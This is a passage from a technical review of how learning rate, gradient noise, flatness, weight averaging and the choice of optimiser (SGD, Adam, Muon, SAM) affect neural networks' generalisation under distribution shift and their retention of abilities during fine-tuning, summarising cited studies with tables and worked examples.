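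In the middle case, a doesn't affect the growth, so all features grow at the same pace and weak ones reach their targets first. The table uses these formulas to show how long features with four of the strengths in Jacobs and Burkholz's simulations take to reach half their targets from a starting strength of 0.0001. The units differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

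| Target strength a | Gradient descent | Muon without noise | Muon with strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

Noise restores the order, with stronger features growing faster, because it makes Muon's average update depend on the gradient's size. Without noise, Muon in effect keeps only the gradient's sign along a single feature, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both become 1. With bell-curve noise of standard deviation 1, a gradient of 0.1 has a positive sign only slightly more than half the time, and its average sign is 0.08. For a gradient of 0.2, the average is 0.16. Over many steps, the average update is therefore roughly proportional to the gradient when the gradient is small. The same argument works for symmetric noise with infinite variance, because the sign stays between -1 and 1 however extreme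 the noise is.

The proof assumes that gradient noise is equally strong in every direction and shrinks as the loss falls. For a two-layer model, it predicts a clear difference in growth rates, but not the long delays between features that Jacobs and Burkholz saw when they trained with small batches. Adding layers makes the separation stronger.

In a separate experiment, they trained a 20-layer linear model on 40 examples with 100 inputs each, only five of which mattered. They used sign descent, a simpler relative of Muon that keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient. With full-batch gradients, the model fitted the training data but relied on many irrelevant inputs. With small batches, or with artificial noise added to the full-batch gradient, it found the five relevant ones. Of their experiments, this comes closest to a test under distribution shift, since a linear model with the right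 coefficients predicts correctly however the inputs are distributed. But they chose a sparse true rule, which suits an optimiser that favours sparse solutions.

For larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured validation accuracy and effective rank, which estimates how many directions a weight matrix uses. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks, and large batches tended to reduce accuracy. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, and accuracy in predicting text fell slightly, from 40.79% to 40.18%. When the learning rate rose in proportion, accuracy was 40.78%. The large-batch runs at the fixed rate also took fewer steps of the same size, so their loss of accuracy may not be due to lower noise.

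Neither measure shows how the networks would perform on shifted data. Learning strong features first would help only if the core feature were the strongest. In a dataset like Colored MNIST, where colour is easier to learn than shape, small-batch noise could lead a network trained with Muon to learn colour first.

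## Do flatter solutions hold up better under distribution shift?

Some methods that find flatter solutions improve accuracy under distribution shift, but flatness predicts that accuracy poorly, and in some experiments the flatter models did worse. Large steps and gradient noise keep training out of regions where the loss curves sharply. In theory this should help, because if a new environment moves the loss surface slightly, the loss rises much more for a model in a sharp minimum than for one in a flat minimum.

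A single weight is enough to work this out. Suppose the training loss is ½λx², which is lowest at x = 0, and the loss in the new environment has the same shape but is lowest at x = δ. Training leaves the weight at 0, where the new loss is

½λ(0 − δ)² = λδ²/2

With δ = 0.1, the added loss is 1 at a curvature of 200 and 0.1 at a curvature of 20. If training at learning rate η ends at the stability limit, where the curvature λ is 2/η, the added loss is δ²/η. Multiplying the learning rate by ten would then divide the added loss by ten.

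This calculation assumes that the minimum moves equally far for sharp and flat solutions and that the loss has the same curvature in both environments, but either assumption can fail.

### Two problems with the argument

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues argued against using flatness to explain generalisation. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but can greatly change the sharpness. Such rescaling can therefore make a solution arbitrarily sharp without affecting its accuracy on any data.

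The two-weight model from the previous section, whose weights have to multiply to give an output of 4, shows how a flatter solution can do no better under distribution shift. With half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness is 8 for the balanced solution, with weights of 2 and 2, and about 64 for an unbalanced one, with weights of 8 and 0.5. Suppose a new environment requires an output of 5. Both solutions still output 4, so both have a loss of ½. The nearest weights that give 5 are about 0.33 away from the balanced solution but only 0.12 away from the unbalanced one. The sharper solution's shorter distance to weights that fit the new environment cancels the effect of its greater curvature on the loss.

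*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that, in practice, rescaling often distorts comparisons between models trained with different optimisers. Some measures of sharpness don't change under rescaling, but *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) points out that even these can differ in how well they track generalisation.

The assumption about curvature fails for spurious features. The linear model from the hospital example, with weight c on the core feature and s on the spurious one, shows this if both features always equal the label in training. Half its squared error is then ½(c + s − 1)², so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and the curvature is the same at all of them. If the spurious feature reverses in the new environment, the loss becomes ½(c − s − 1)², which is 0 for a model that uses only the core feature and 2 for one that uses only the spurious feature. The two solutions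 were equally flat in training, so no measure of flatness could have distinguished them.

### Methods that seek flat solutions

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) optimises for flatness directly. At each step it moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This lowers the loss both at the weights and in a neighbourhood around them, but requires two gradient computations per step.

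In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an image network pretrained on ImageNet and averaged its weights after every step, starting when the validation loss stopped improving and ending when it had clearly begun to rise. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, moving the weights a fixed distance in random directions raised the loss less for SWAD than for ordinary training or SAM.

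They then tested the method on five of DomainBed's datasets. The table shows accuracy (%) in the held-out environments:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | SAM | SWAD | SWAD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| OfficeHome | 67.6 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.8 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 45.3 |
| DomainNet | 44.0 | 44.3 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
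| Average | 64.2 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 65.5 |

Cha and colleagues gained 2.7 points over their own rerun of the baseline, as the table shows, which is a large gain for DomainBed. The 3.6-point gain they advertise is over a published baseline of 63.3%. They trained for three times as long as usual on DomainNet, which alone raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 40.9% to 44.0%.

Better accuracy on familiar data doesn't explain SWAD's advantage in unseen environments. A separate comparison on PACS tested it against CutMix, a method that pastes patches of one training image into another. The two had almost the same accuracy on new images from the training environments (97.7% for SWAD and 97.6% for CutMix), but in unseen environments SWAD scored 87.1% and CutMix 83.8%. SWAD also helped when Cha and colleagues trained on ImageNet without environment labels. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on the ordinary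 test, by 2.1 points on artistic renderings of the same classes, and from 8.7% to 11.8% on a test with misleading backgrounds.

SAM, by contrast, averaged only 0.3 points more than ordinary training and lost 4.5 points on Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) describes a possible reason. When environments differ in difficulty or size, the one with the largest gradient determines the direction of SAM's uphill move, which disrupts training for the others. A variant of SAM that also keeps losses similar across environments did better, particularly on Terra Incognita.

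Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report a larger benefit from SAM on four smaller shifts:

| Shift | Adam | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3 | 26.1 |
| Digits with all pixel values raised | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| Forest types at different distances from water | 69.8 | 72.3 |
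| School portraits from different decades | 86.4 | 87.8 |

Their headline figure of 4.76% is a relative improvement. The average gain is 3.4 percentage points, and most of it comes from the digits with raised pixel values. A more serious problem is that they ran SAM at a learning rate of 0.01 and the Adam baseline at 0.001, so some or all of the gain could come from the higher learning rate.

### Is averaging the same as lowering the learning rate?

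Averaging weights and decaying the learning rate both reduce the noise in the final model, and the arithmetic behind them is nearly the same. Suppose training starts from weights θ and makes three updates, u₁, u₂ and u₃. The average of the weights after each update is

θ + u₁ + ⅔u₂ + ⅓u₃

Training with a learning rate that fell linearly over the three steps would end at the same place if the gradients didn't change. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (2023) derives this rule for any number of steps, and *WSM* (2025) uses a more general version to replace learning-rate decay with checkpoint merging in language-model pretraining.

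In real training, the gradients do change. A run with averaging computes each gradient at weights reached by full-length steps, so it keeps progressing quickly along shallow directions. It also stays under the sharpness limit set by the large learning rate, whereas decaying the rate would raise that limit.

On ordinary validation data, weight averaging and learning rate decay can only partly substitute for each other. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) reports that averaged checkpoints closely match a run with faster decay, and that averaging helps less when the learning rate already falls to zero. Replacing decay entirely with averaging gave worse results. Since SWAD collects its weights at a constant learning rate, ordinary training may be able to gain some of the same advantage from decay.

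### Flatness or ensembling?

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that averaging works for a reason unrelated to flatness. When several sets of weights are close together, a model with the average weights makes nearly the same predictions as an ensemble, which averages the predictions of the separate models. For M models, the expected squared error is then roughly

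bias² + V/M + (1 − 1/M)C

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. V is the variance of a single model's predictions between runs, and C is the covariance between two models, which is high when they make the same mistakes. If V is 1 and C is 0.4, averaging 20 models leaves the bias unchanged but cuts the rest of the error from 1 to 0.43.

On this account, averaging helps most when the new inputs look unfamiliar, because separately trained models then disagree and V is large. It shouldn't help when a spurious correlation reverses, because all the models make the same mistake. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that weight averaging fails on DomainBed's Colored MNIST. Barsbey and colleagues saw large learning rates help most on this kind of shift, so large learning rates probably help with coloured digits for a different reason than SWAD helps with paintings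 and sketches.

Ramé and colleagues also compared flatness with accuracy directly. They trained networks on three of the environments in OfficeHome and tested them on the fourth, which contains artwork. SAM's solutions were about as flat as those from averaging weights along a single run, but less accurate on the artwork. Combining the two methods gave the flattest solutions but was no more accurate than averaging alone. Averaging the weights of 20 separate runs scored 67.3%, or 66.7% when each run used SAM. Ramé and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the models too similar, which raises C.

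Cha and colleagues' theory for SWAD doesn't settle whether flatter solutions hold up better under shift either. They prove that the error in a new environment is at most the highest training loss within a distance γ of the solution, plus a term for how much the environments' inputs differ, plus a term for the limited amount of data. Ramé and colleagues object that the first two terms don't interact, so flatness lowers the bound by the same amount whether or not the distribution shifts. The bound is also very loose. The loss can't exceed 1 in this theorem, and the input term is already close to 1 for environments with almost no inputs in common, such as photographs and sketches.

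### Do flatter models do better?

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of the correlation in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. To deal with rescaling, they used adaptive sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight model, raising both weights by 1% raises the output by about 2%, whether the weights are 2 and 2 or 8 and 0.5. They also repeated the measurements with standardised logits, because greater confidence alone can make a classifier look flatter.

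| Models | What varied between them | Test under shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Renderings, sketches, difficult photographs | Flatter models did worse without standardised logits; no consistent benefit with them |
| 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length and other settings | The same | Flatter models consistently did worse |
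| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | Random seed only | HANS | Almost no relation |
| ResNets and transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | Corrupted images | No clear relation |

The CLIP models are a counterexample to the flatness argument. Those fine-tuned at larger learning rates tended to be flatter, as the argument predicts, but were less accurate on the shifted images. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to large steps changing pretrained features that were already robust.

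The BERT models came from McCoy and colleagues' experiment and all had the same learning rate, so sharpness could not predict their error by reflecting differences in learning rate. It hardly predicted their error at all. On one part of HANS, the models' error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%, yet the rank correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order.

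Among CIFAR-10 ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter networks did have lower error on ordinary test images. But they also tended to have been trained with larger learning rates. A larger learning rate could produce the same correlation by lowering error in some other way and making the networks flatter as a side effect.

### Changing flatness without changing the learning rate

Changing flatness while holding the learning rate fixed is a better test of whether flatness causes robustness. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, did this with small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 97 or 113. Networks trained on this task can show grokking, where they memorise the training examples first and learn the rule much later. Harwani trained each network on 30% of the possible pairs and counted it as generalising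 once its accuracy passed 99% on both those pairs and the rest.

None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although they had the flattest solutions. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised. In one setting, the solutions found with weight decay alone were about 80 times as sharp as those found by SAM with a small ρ, but their held-out accuracy was essentially 100%, compared with about 31% for SAM. Adding SAM to weight decay sped up the transition to generalisation by up to a factor of four in epochs, though each SAM step takes twice as much computation.

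The held-out pairs come from the same task, so the experiment doesn't test distribution shift. Confidence may also account for some of the flatness. With logistic loss, raising a linear classifier's margin from 1 to 5 reduces the curvature about thirtyfold without changing any answer. Still, the experiment shows that making a network flatter isn't enough to make it learn the general rule.

Earlier results on spurious features are mixed. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, ASAM, a version of SAM that accounts for weight rescaling, nearly matched a large learning rate on Colored MNIST but did far worse on MNIST-CIFAR. If large steps helped mainly by finding flatter solutions, ASAM should have worked on both datasets, since it seeks flatness directly.

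Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that sharper solutions can be more robust than flatter ones. They trained image networks from the same seeds with and without weight decay, data augmentation or SAM. The networks trained with one of these techniques were often more accurate and more robust than those trained without, but also sharper, according to measures designed to be unaffected by rescaling. This was true even of SAM, which is designed to find flat solutions. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that a network may need to be sharp to represent a more precise decision boundary.

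Flatness therefore looks more like a by-product of large steps than the reason they improve robustness. It may also be a by-product of small weights. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) points to a matrix-recovery problem in which flat solutions lie close to the smallest-norm solution, which provably generalises. A link between flatness and small weights would fit Harwani's results and those of Barsbey and colleagues, who found that an L2 penalty on the weights did about as well as a large learning rate.

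The evidence for language models is thin. It includes the BERT comparison, but *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers have barely examined how sharpness relates to generalisation in LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links flatter pretrained models to less forgetting during fine-tuning, so sharpness may matter more for retention than for robustness to new inputs.

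## Does the choice of optimiser change generalisation to new environments?

Changing the optimiser often changes accuracy in new environments, usually by a few percentage points and occasionally by 20, but no optimiser is best in every case. SGD generalised better than Adam in the largest comparison, but Adam did better in a later study. In a 2026 study of Muon, changing the brightness of a single pixel was enough to reverse which optimiser did better.

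Like learning rate and gradient noise, the choice of optimiser affects how far the weights move. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01. SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 moves them by 0.1 and 0.001 per step, while Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 moves both by about 0.001. Switching to Adam therefore cuts the first weight's step to about a hundredth and leaves the second's about the same, whereas changing SGD's learning rate would scale both steps equally. Muon similarly evens out step sizes across directions in a weight matrix.

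Adam's behaviour depends on a small constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, which it adds to the typical size of a weight's gradient before dividing by the total. If ε were 1, the two steps in the example would differ by a factor of 50, and Adam would behave much like SGD with momentum. If ε can be tuned freely enough, Adam should never do worse than SGD, so comparing the two is only informative if ε stays small.

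### The case for SGD

Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained more than 20,000 models with five optimisers. Three were non-adaptive (plain SGD and two versions with momentum), and two, Adam and RMSProp, were adaptive, meaning that they rescale each weight's step. The ten datasets were the seven in DomainBed, two collections of online text, and the Backgrounds Challenge, which pastes the object from one photograph onto the background of another. Two of the datasets were each used with two different networks, making 12 tasks in total.

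Each optimiser had between 200 and 1,160 trials on each dataset. An automatic search chose the settings, using accuracy on validation data from the training environments. Adam's ε stayed at or below 0.001 to keep the optimiser adaptive.

Naganuma and colleagues report that non-adaptive optimisers did better out of distribution on 11 of the 12 tasks when in-distribution performance was equal. The count uses the ten runs with the highest validation accuracy for each optimiser. Two of the 11 wins are on Colored MNIST, where every optimiser scored about 10% because every network relied on colour, so those two wins aren't evidence for either type of optimiser.

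A closer approximation to a matched comparison averages all the runs in the top band of validation accuracy. On that measure, non-adaptive optimisers won nine tasks. The table shows accuracy (%) in the new environment for momentum SGD and Adam:

| Task | Momentum SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 96.8 | 94.5 |
| PACS | 78.6 | 70.9 |
| PACS, with a transformer | 87.1 | 85.2 |
| OfficeHome | 60.4 | 57.7 |
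| Terra Incognita | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| DomainNet | 57.4 | 56.1 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 75.0 | 69.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 52.2 | 51.3 |
| CivilComments | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Colored MNIST, with a ResNet-20 | 19.6 | 21.7 |

Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On Terra Incognita, the gap is 1.4 points, and the standard deviation within the band is about 8 for both optimisers. But on CivilComments, a toxic comment detection task scored on the worst group, the gap is 21 points and the standard deviations are about 7.

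Naganuma and colleagues tested whether Adam did worse because it trains faster and so overfits sooner. They compared each run's final accuracy with its accuracy at an earlier stopping point. On PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, stopping early made little difference to Adam, so speed alone doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Adaptive optimisers score much higher than non-adaptive ones on Colored MNIST when the best run is chosen using the test data. RMSProp then reaches 89.3% and Adam 73.9%, while no non-adaptive optimiser exceeds 40.6%. But 15% of the labels in this version of the dataset are wrong, so a network that read every digit perfectly would score only 85%. A network that had learned the colour rule backwards would score 90%, because the colours reverse in the test environment. RMSProp's best run therefore can't have relied on shape alone, and choosing by test accuracy may have selected a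 network that used colour the wrong way round. Naganuma and colleagues instead say Adam did better because it memorised the training examples, including the wrong labels, which happened to weaken its dependence on colour.

### The case for Adam

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that SGD is more prone than Adam to simplicity bias, the tendency to learn the simplest rule that fits the training data. The theory uses points on a plane, with the negative examples in one cluster on the left and the positive examples in two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends, so that a point far above or below the middle counts as positive even if it is slightly to the left.

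The analysis covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and fixed output weights, trained on unlimited data. If a neuron raises the score for the positive class and initially points up and to the right, its gradient has a large horizontal part, because moving right helps classify both positive clusters. The vertical part is smaller, because the high cluster pulls the neuron up and the low one pulls it down. Gradient descent moves the neuron in proportion to these two parts, so it turns towards the horizontal. As it turns, it responds more equally to the two clusters, and the vertical pull weakens further. In the end every neuron is horizontal and the network's decision boundary is a vertical line.

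Vasudeva and colleagues study a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. The vertical step is then as long as the horizontal one, even when the vertical gradient is much smaller. Neurons that push the output towards the positive class end up pointing diagonally, some up and some down, which gives the network a bent boundary. They prove that, under certain conditions, this boundary makes fewer errors than the vertical line. In simulations with ordinary Adam, the bent boundary was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate on new data from the same distribution.

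The proof for gradient descent assumes infinitely small steps, so it doesn't apply to SGD with a large learning rate. This gap matters because Barsbey and colleagues found that SGD relied most on spurious features when its learning rate was small.

The matching experiment used handwritten digits with a coloured 2×2-pixel patch in the corner. Zeros had a red patch, ones and twos had a green one, and the network had to tell the zeros from the rest. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network to the same training loss with SGD and with Adam, then tested it on digits with the patch colours swapped. A network that used only the patch would score 0%, and one that used only the digit could score 100%. The Adam-trained network scored 86% and the SGD-trained network 66.6%, so the Adam-trained network relied more on the digit. The SGD-trained network made the same predictions as a linear classifier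 on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam-trained network, as one would expect if SGD had found a simpler rule.

The comparison is at equal training loss, but it used only one learning rate for each optimiser (0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam), so the result doesn't show whether SGD would have done as well as Adam at a higher rate.

Adam also did better on a version of MNIST-CIFAR with photographs of cars and trucks, where the digit matches the label 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst group was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD, so both networks mostly followed the digit. When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy rose to 84.7% with Adam and 71.0% with SGD. Both networks had therefore learned much about vehicles that their original last layer hardly used, and the network trained with Adam had learned more. Vasudeva and colleagues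 also report higher worst-group accuracy with Adam on Waterbirds, CelebA, the language task MultiNLI and CivilComments, though the CivilComments result contradicts the earlier study.

### How one pixel reverses the result

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, find that simplicity bias can help as well as harm. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position set by the digit, so either the pixel or the digit's shape was enough to predict the label in training. They trained a small convolutional network with each of SGD, Muon and Adam, choosing the best learning rate for each from a sweep. They then tested the networks on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in a different digit's position.

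When the pixel was dim, SGD was more accurate than Muon on digits without it, but Muon did better as the pixel got brighter. A similar reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel, on a test where the pixel pointed to the wrong answer. At the standard brightness, Adam also did worse than SGD, unlike in the coloured-patch experiment.

These comparisons use each network's highest accuracy on the shifted test at any point in training. Someone without shifted data wouldn't know when to stop training to get that accuracy. At the standard brightness, though, the difference between the optimisers didn't depend entirely on the stopping point. After 100 passes through the data, the network trained with SGD still followed the digit more often than the pixel when the two disagreed.

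This happens because SGD learns the strongest feature first, while Muon learns several together. In a two-layer linear network, a feature's strength is how strongly it correlates with the output, and brightening the pixel makes it a stronger feature.

For gradient descent and a simplified Muon without momentum or gradient noise, Dragutinović and colleagues derive the same growth formulas as Jacobs and Burkholz, apart from constants. With these, one can work out how much of the network's response comes from the digit early in training. Let the digit have strength 1, start both features at 0.001, and stop when the stronger one reaches 90% of its target:

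| Strength of the pixel | Digit's share with gradient descent | Digit's share with simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 64% |
| 2 | 6% | 36% |

With the weak pixel, gradient descent has learned almost nothing but the digit, which is ideal if the pixel then disappears or moves. With the strong pixel, it has learned almost nothing but the pixel, and Muon's more even mixture is safer. The same rule produces both outcomes, so "simple" features aren't inherently spurious or core. (Small-batch noise partly restores the strongest-first order in Muon, as Jacobs and Burkholz found, so the contrast may be sharper with larger batches.)

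This could also explain why Adam beat SGD in the patch experiment. Four coloured pixels in every image of one of two classes are a much stronger signal than a single pixel whose position depends on which of ten classes the image belongs to. The patch was probably the dominant feature in the four-pixel experiment, and the digit in the single-pixel one.

But the linear theory explains only a temporary difference. If training continues, either optimiser learns both features completely, and the digit's share ends at 67% with the weak pixel and 33% with the strong one. In the real network, the difference lasted. One possible reason is that these experiments used cross-entropy, so the feature SGD learns first could leave little gradient for learning the other, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis. Dragutinović and colleagues could still read both features from the last hidden layer throughout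 training, so the weaker feature was present but had less influence on the answer.

### When the strongest feature is the general one

Learning the strongest feature first can also help a network find a rule that many tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input sources and seven outputs, connected through one hidden layer. Each source encoded the same four numbers in a different way, and the task was always the same mapping from numbers to vectors. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output.

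The networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon fitted the training pairings equally well, but only the SGD network gave correct answers for pairings it had never seen. A hidden feature used for every pairing receives gradient from all of them, so under SGD it grows faster than a feature used for only one. Muon removes this advantage by making the updates equally strong, so the network can memorise the pairings separately.

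A similar difference appeared in a small transformer trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed jumps. Its training included forward jumps of 1, 2 and 3, but only backward jumps of 1 and 3. When trained with SGD, it was almost as accurate on backward jumps of 2 as on forward jumps of 2. When trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW, it did badly on backward jumps of 2.

This result is fragile. SGD's network also failed on the new jump when Dragutinović and colleagues added layer normalisation or ordinary feed-forward layers, or replaced squared error with cross-entropy. Language models normally use all three, so the experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to make them generalise better. The experiment does show that two optimisers can both fit the training data while only one finds the common rule.

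### Can the findings be reconciled?

The strength of the spurious feature explains the digit experiments well, and the Muon study is the only one of the three that varied it directly. This explanation is harder to apply to photographs. It would fit SGD's 6-point lead on the Backgrounds Challenge if objects were a stronger signal than backgrounds, but that is a guess made after seeing the result. One could instead measure each feature's strength in advance, for example by timing how quickly a network learns it when the other feature is absent, and then predict which optimiser will generalise better.

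The kind of shift doesn't explain the results either. Most of SGD's wins are on new image styles or new sources, without a planted cue, and many of Adam's are on spurious correlations. But Adam also wins by nearly 7 points on Rotated MNIST, which has no planted cue, and SGD wins on the Backgrounds Challenge, where the cue is misleading by design.

The starting weights better match the pattern of which optimiser won. For DomainBed's photographs, Naganuma and colleagues followed the benchmark's usual procedure of fine-tuning a pretrained network, and they used a pretrained language model for the two text datasets. If the transformer was also pretrained, as its accuracy suggests, SGD won all eight tasks that began from pretrained weights. Adam won three of the four tasks that began from random weights, which were the Backgrounds Challenge and those using small networks on digit images.

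Unequal step lengths might explain that pattern. Naganuma and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates, 0.00001 to 0.01, for all five optimisers. For a weight with a gradient of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a step of 0.00001 with plain SGD and about 0.01 with Adam, so the search included much longer steps for Adam. If long steps help networks trained from scratch and damage pretrained ones, Adam should do better in the first case and worse in the second, as it did on every task except the Backgrounds Challenge.

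The Rotated MNIST results support this explanation. Plain SGD scored 82.8%, momentum SGD 87.8% and Adam 94.4%, the order expected if the networks needed longer steps than SGD could take within the learning-rate range tested. Barsbey and colleagues got their best results with SGD at learning rates around 0.1, ten times the maximum in that range. However, nobody measured how far the weights moved in these runs, so the explanation is untested.

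The conflicting results on CivilComments remain the main puzzle. Naganuma and colleagues found a large advantage for SGD, while Vasudeva and colleagues found an advantage for Adam, although both measured worst-group accuracy on the same kind of comments. Neither the kind of shift nor the strength of the spurious feature can explain a disagreement on one dataset, and researchers normally start from a pretrained language model in both cases. Tuning is the most obvious possible explanation, because common learning rates for fine-tuning such models with Adam lie near the bottom of the range that Naganuma and colleagues searched. Yet even the best of their 554 Adam runs, chosen using the test data itself, reached only 46.8%, compared with 57.7% for momentum SGD. Settling the question would require training the same language model with both optimisers, choosing the hyperparameter ranges separately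 for each, and comparing runs with equal validation accuracy that had moved equally far from the pretrained weights.

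## Does fine-tuning with small steps preserve what a pretrained model could already do?

A smaller learning rate usually preserves much more of what a pretrained model could already do, and on many tasks the model still learns almost as much. In one study of language models, increasing the rate fivefold improved the score on a medical task by about 2 points but lowered scores on general tests by 31 points. Some tasks, though, need steps large enough to damage the model's earlier abilities, and the evidence from image models is more mixed.

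### Robustness in image models

The older evidence comes from image classifiers. Andreassen and colleagues tested their networks after every pass through the data and found that effective robustness appears and then fades during fine-tuning. Networks that started from random weights never had much of it. The others started from weights pretrained on ImageNet or on JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images. At their peak, the robust networks correctly classified 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

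During the later decline in effective robustness, accuracy on shifted images kept rising, but more slowly than the rise in ordinary accuracy would predict. Stopping at the peak would have given a model with higher effective robustness but lower accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images.

Andreassen and colleagues varied the learning rate, the loss function and whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer, and report that effective robustness wasn't sensitive to any of these. Effective robustness compares models at the same ordinary accuracy, so for these networks a smaller learning rate may only have delayed its decline.

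A small learning rate can also look protective because the model has learned less. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, started from networks that earlier training had made resistant to image corruption. They fine-tuned these networks at several learning rates on the same computing budget, then tested them with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow. At smaller rates, corruption reduced performance by a smaller percentage. But the networks also performed worse on clean images, and the object detectors performed worse on corrupted images too.

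The pretraining data matters too. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB from eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on one variant, measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant.

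Before fine-tuning, an image transformer pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images, averaged 61.5% across the eight variants. The same architecture pretrained on ImageNet alone averaged 42.7%. After fine-tuning on these small datasets, the ImageNet model gained 1.3 points on average, while the LAION-2B model fell below models pretrained on less data. Hwang and colleagues saw this collapse in CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, but not in the models that had learned from labelled images. The collapse grew with the size of the pretraining dataset.

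Their main comparison used a learning rate of 0.001 for every model. A rate that suits a model trained on labels could be too large for CLIP. That difference might also explain why the learning rate had so little effect in Andreassen and colleagues' experiments, where the networks had mostly learned from labels, while Andriushchenko and colleagues found that CLIP models fine-tuned at larger rates were less accurate on shifted images.

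### A fivefold change in learning rate

The usual way to fine-tune a language model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers word by word. Many studies report that SFT on a specialised subject badly damages general abilities. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that these studies often used fairly large learning rates, such as 0.000005 or 0.00002, and tried a smaller one.

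They fine-tuned three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 patient notes, each with a calculation to perform and a worked solution. For each run they kept the checkpoint with the best medical score, then tested it on following instructions, school mathematics and short programming problems. The table shows accuracy (%) on the medical task and the average on the general tests:

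| Model | Medical, η = 0.000001 | Medical, η = 0.000005 | General, η = 0.000001 | General, η = 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

Gemma lost 41 points of general ability at the larger learning rate and did no better on the medical task. Qwen2.5-3B scored 5 points higher on the medical task at the larger rate, so choosing the small rate can mean giving up some medical performance.

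It didn't preserve everything either. When Lin and colleagues averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, the general score was 72.7%, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning at the small rate had still cost a few points. (The averaged models had learned little medicine, with a score of only 19.8%.)

A second task was to judge how well a product matched a shopper's search. When the training answers included reasoning, the smaller learning rate again gave the better trade-off. When they contained only the final label, a learning rate of 0.000005 worked about as well as 0.000001.

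Lin and colleagues explain both results with a bound on how much the loss on general text can rise. If fine-tuning has to lower the loss on the new data by Δ, the rise is at most

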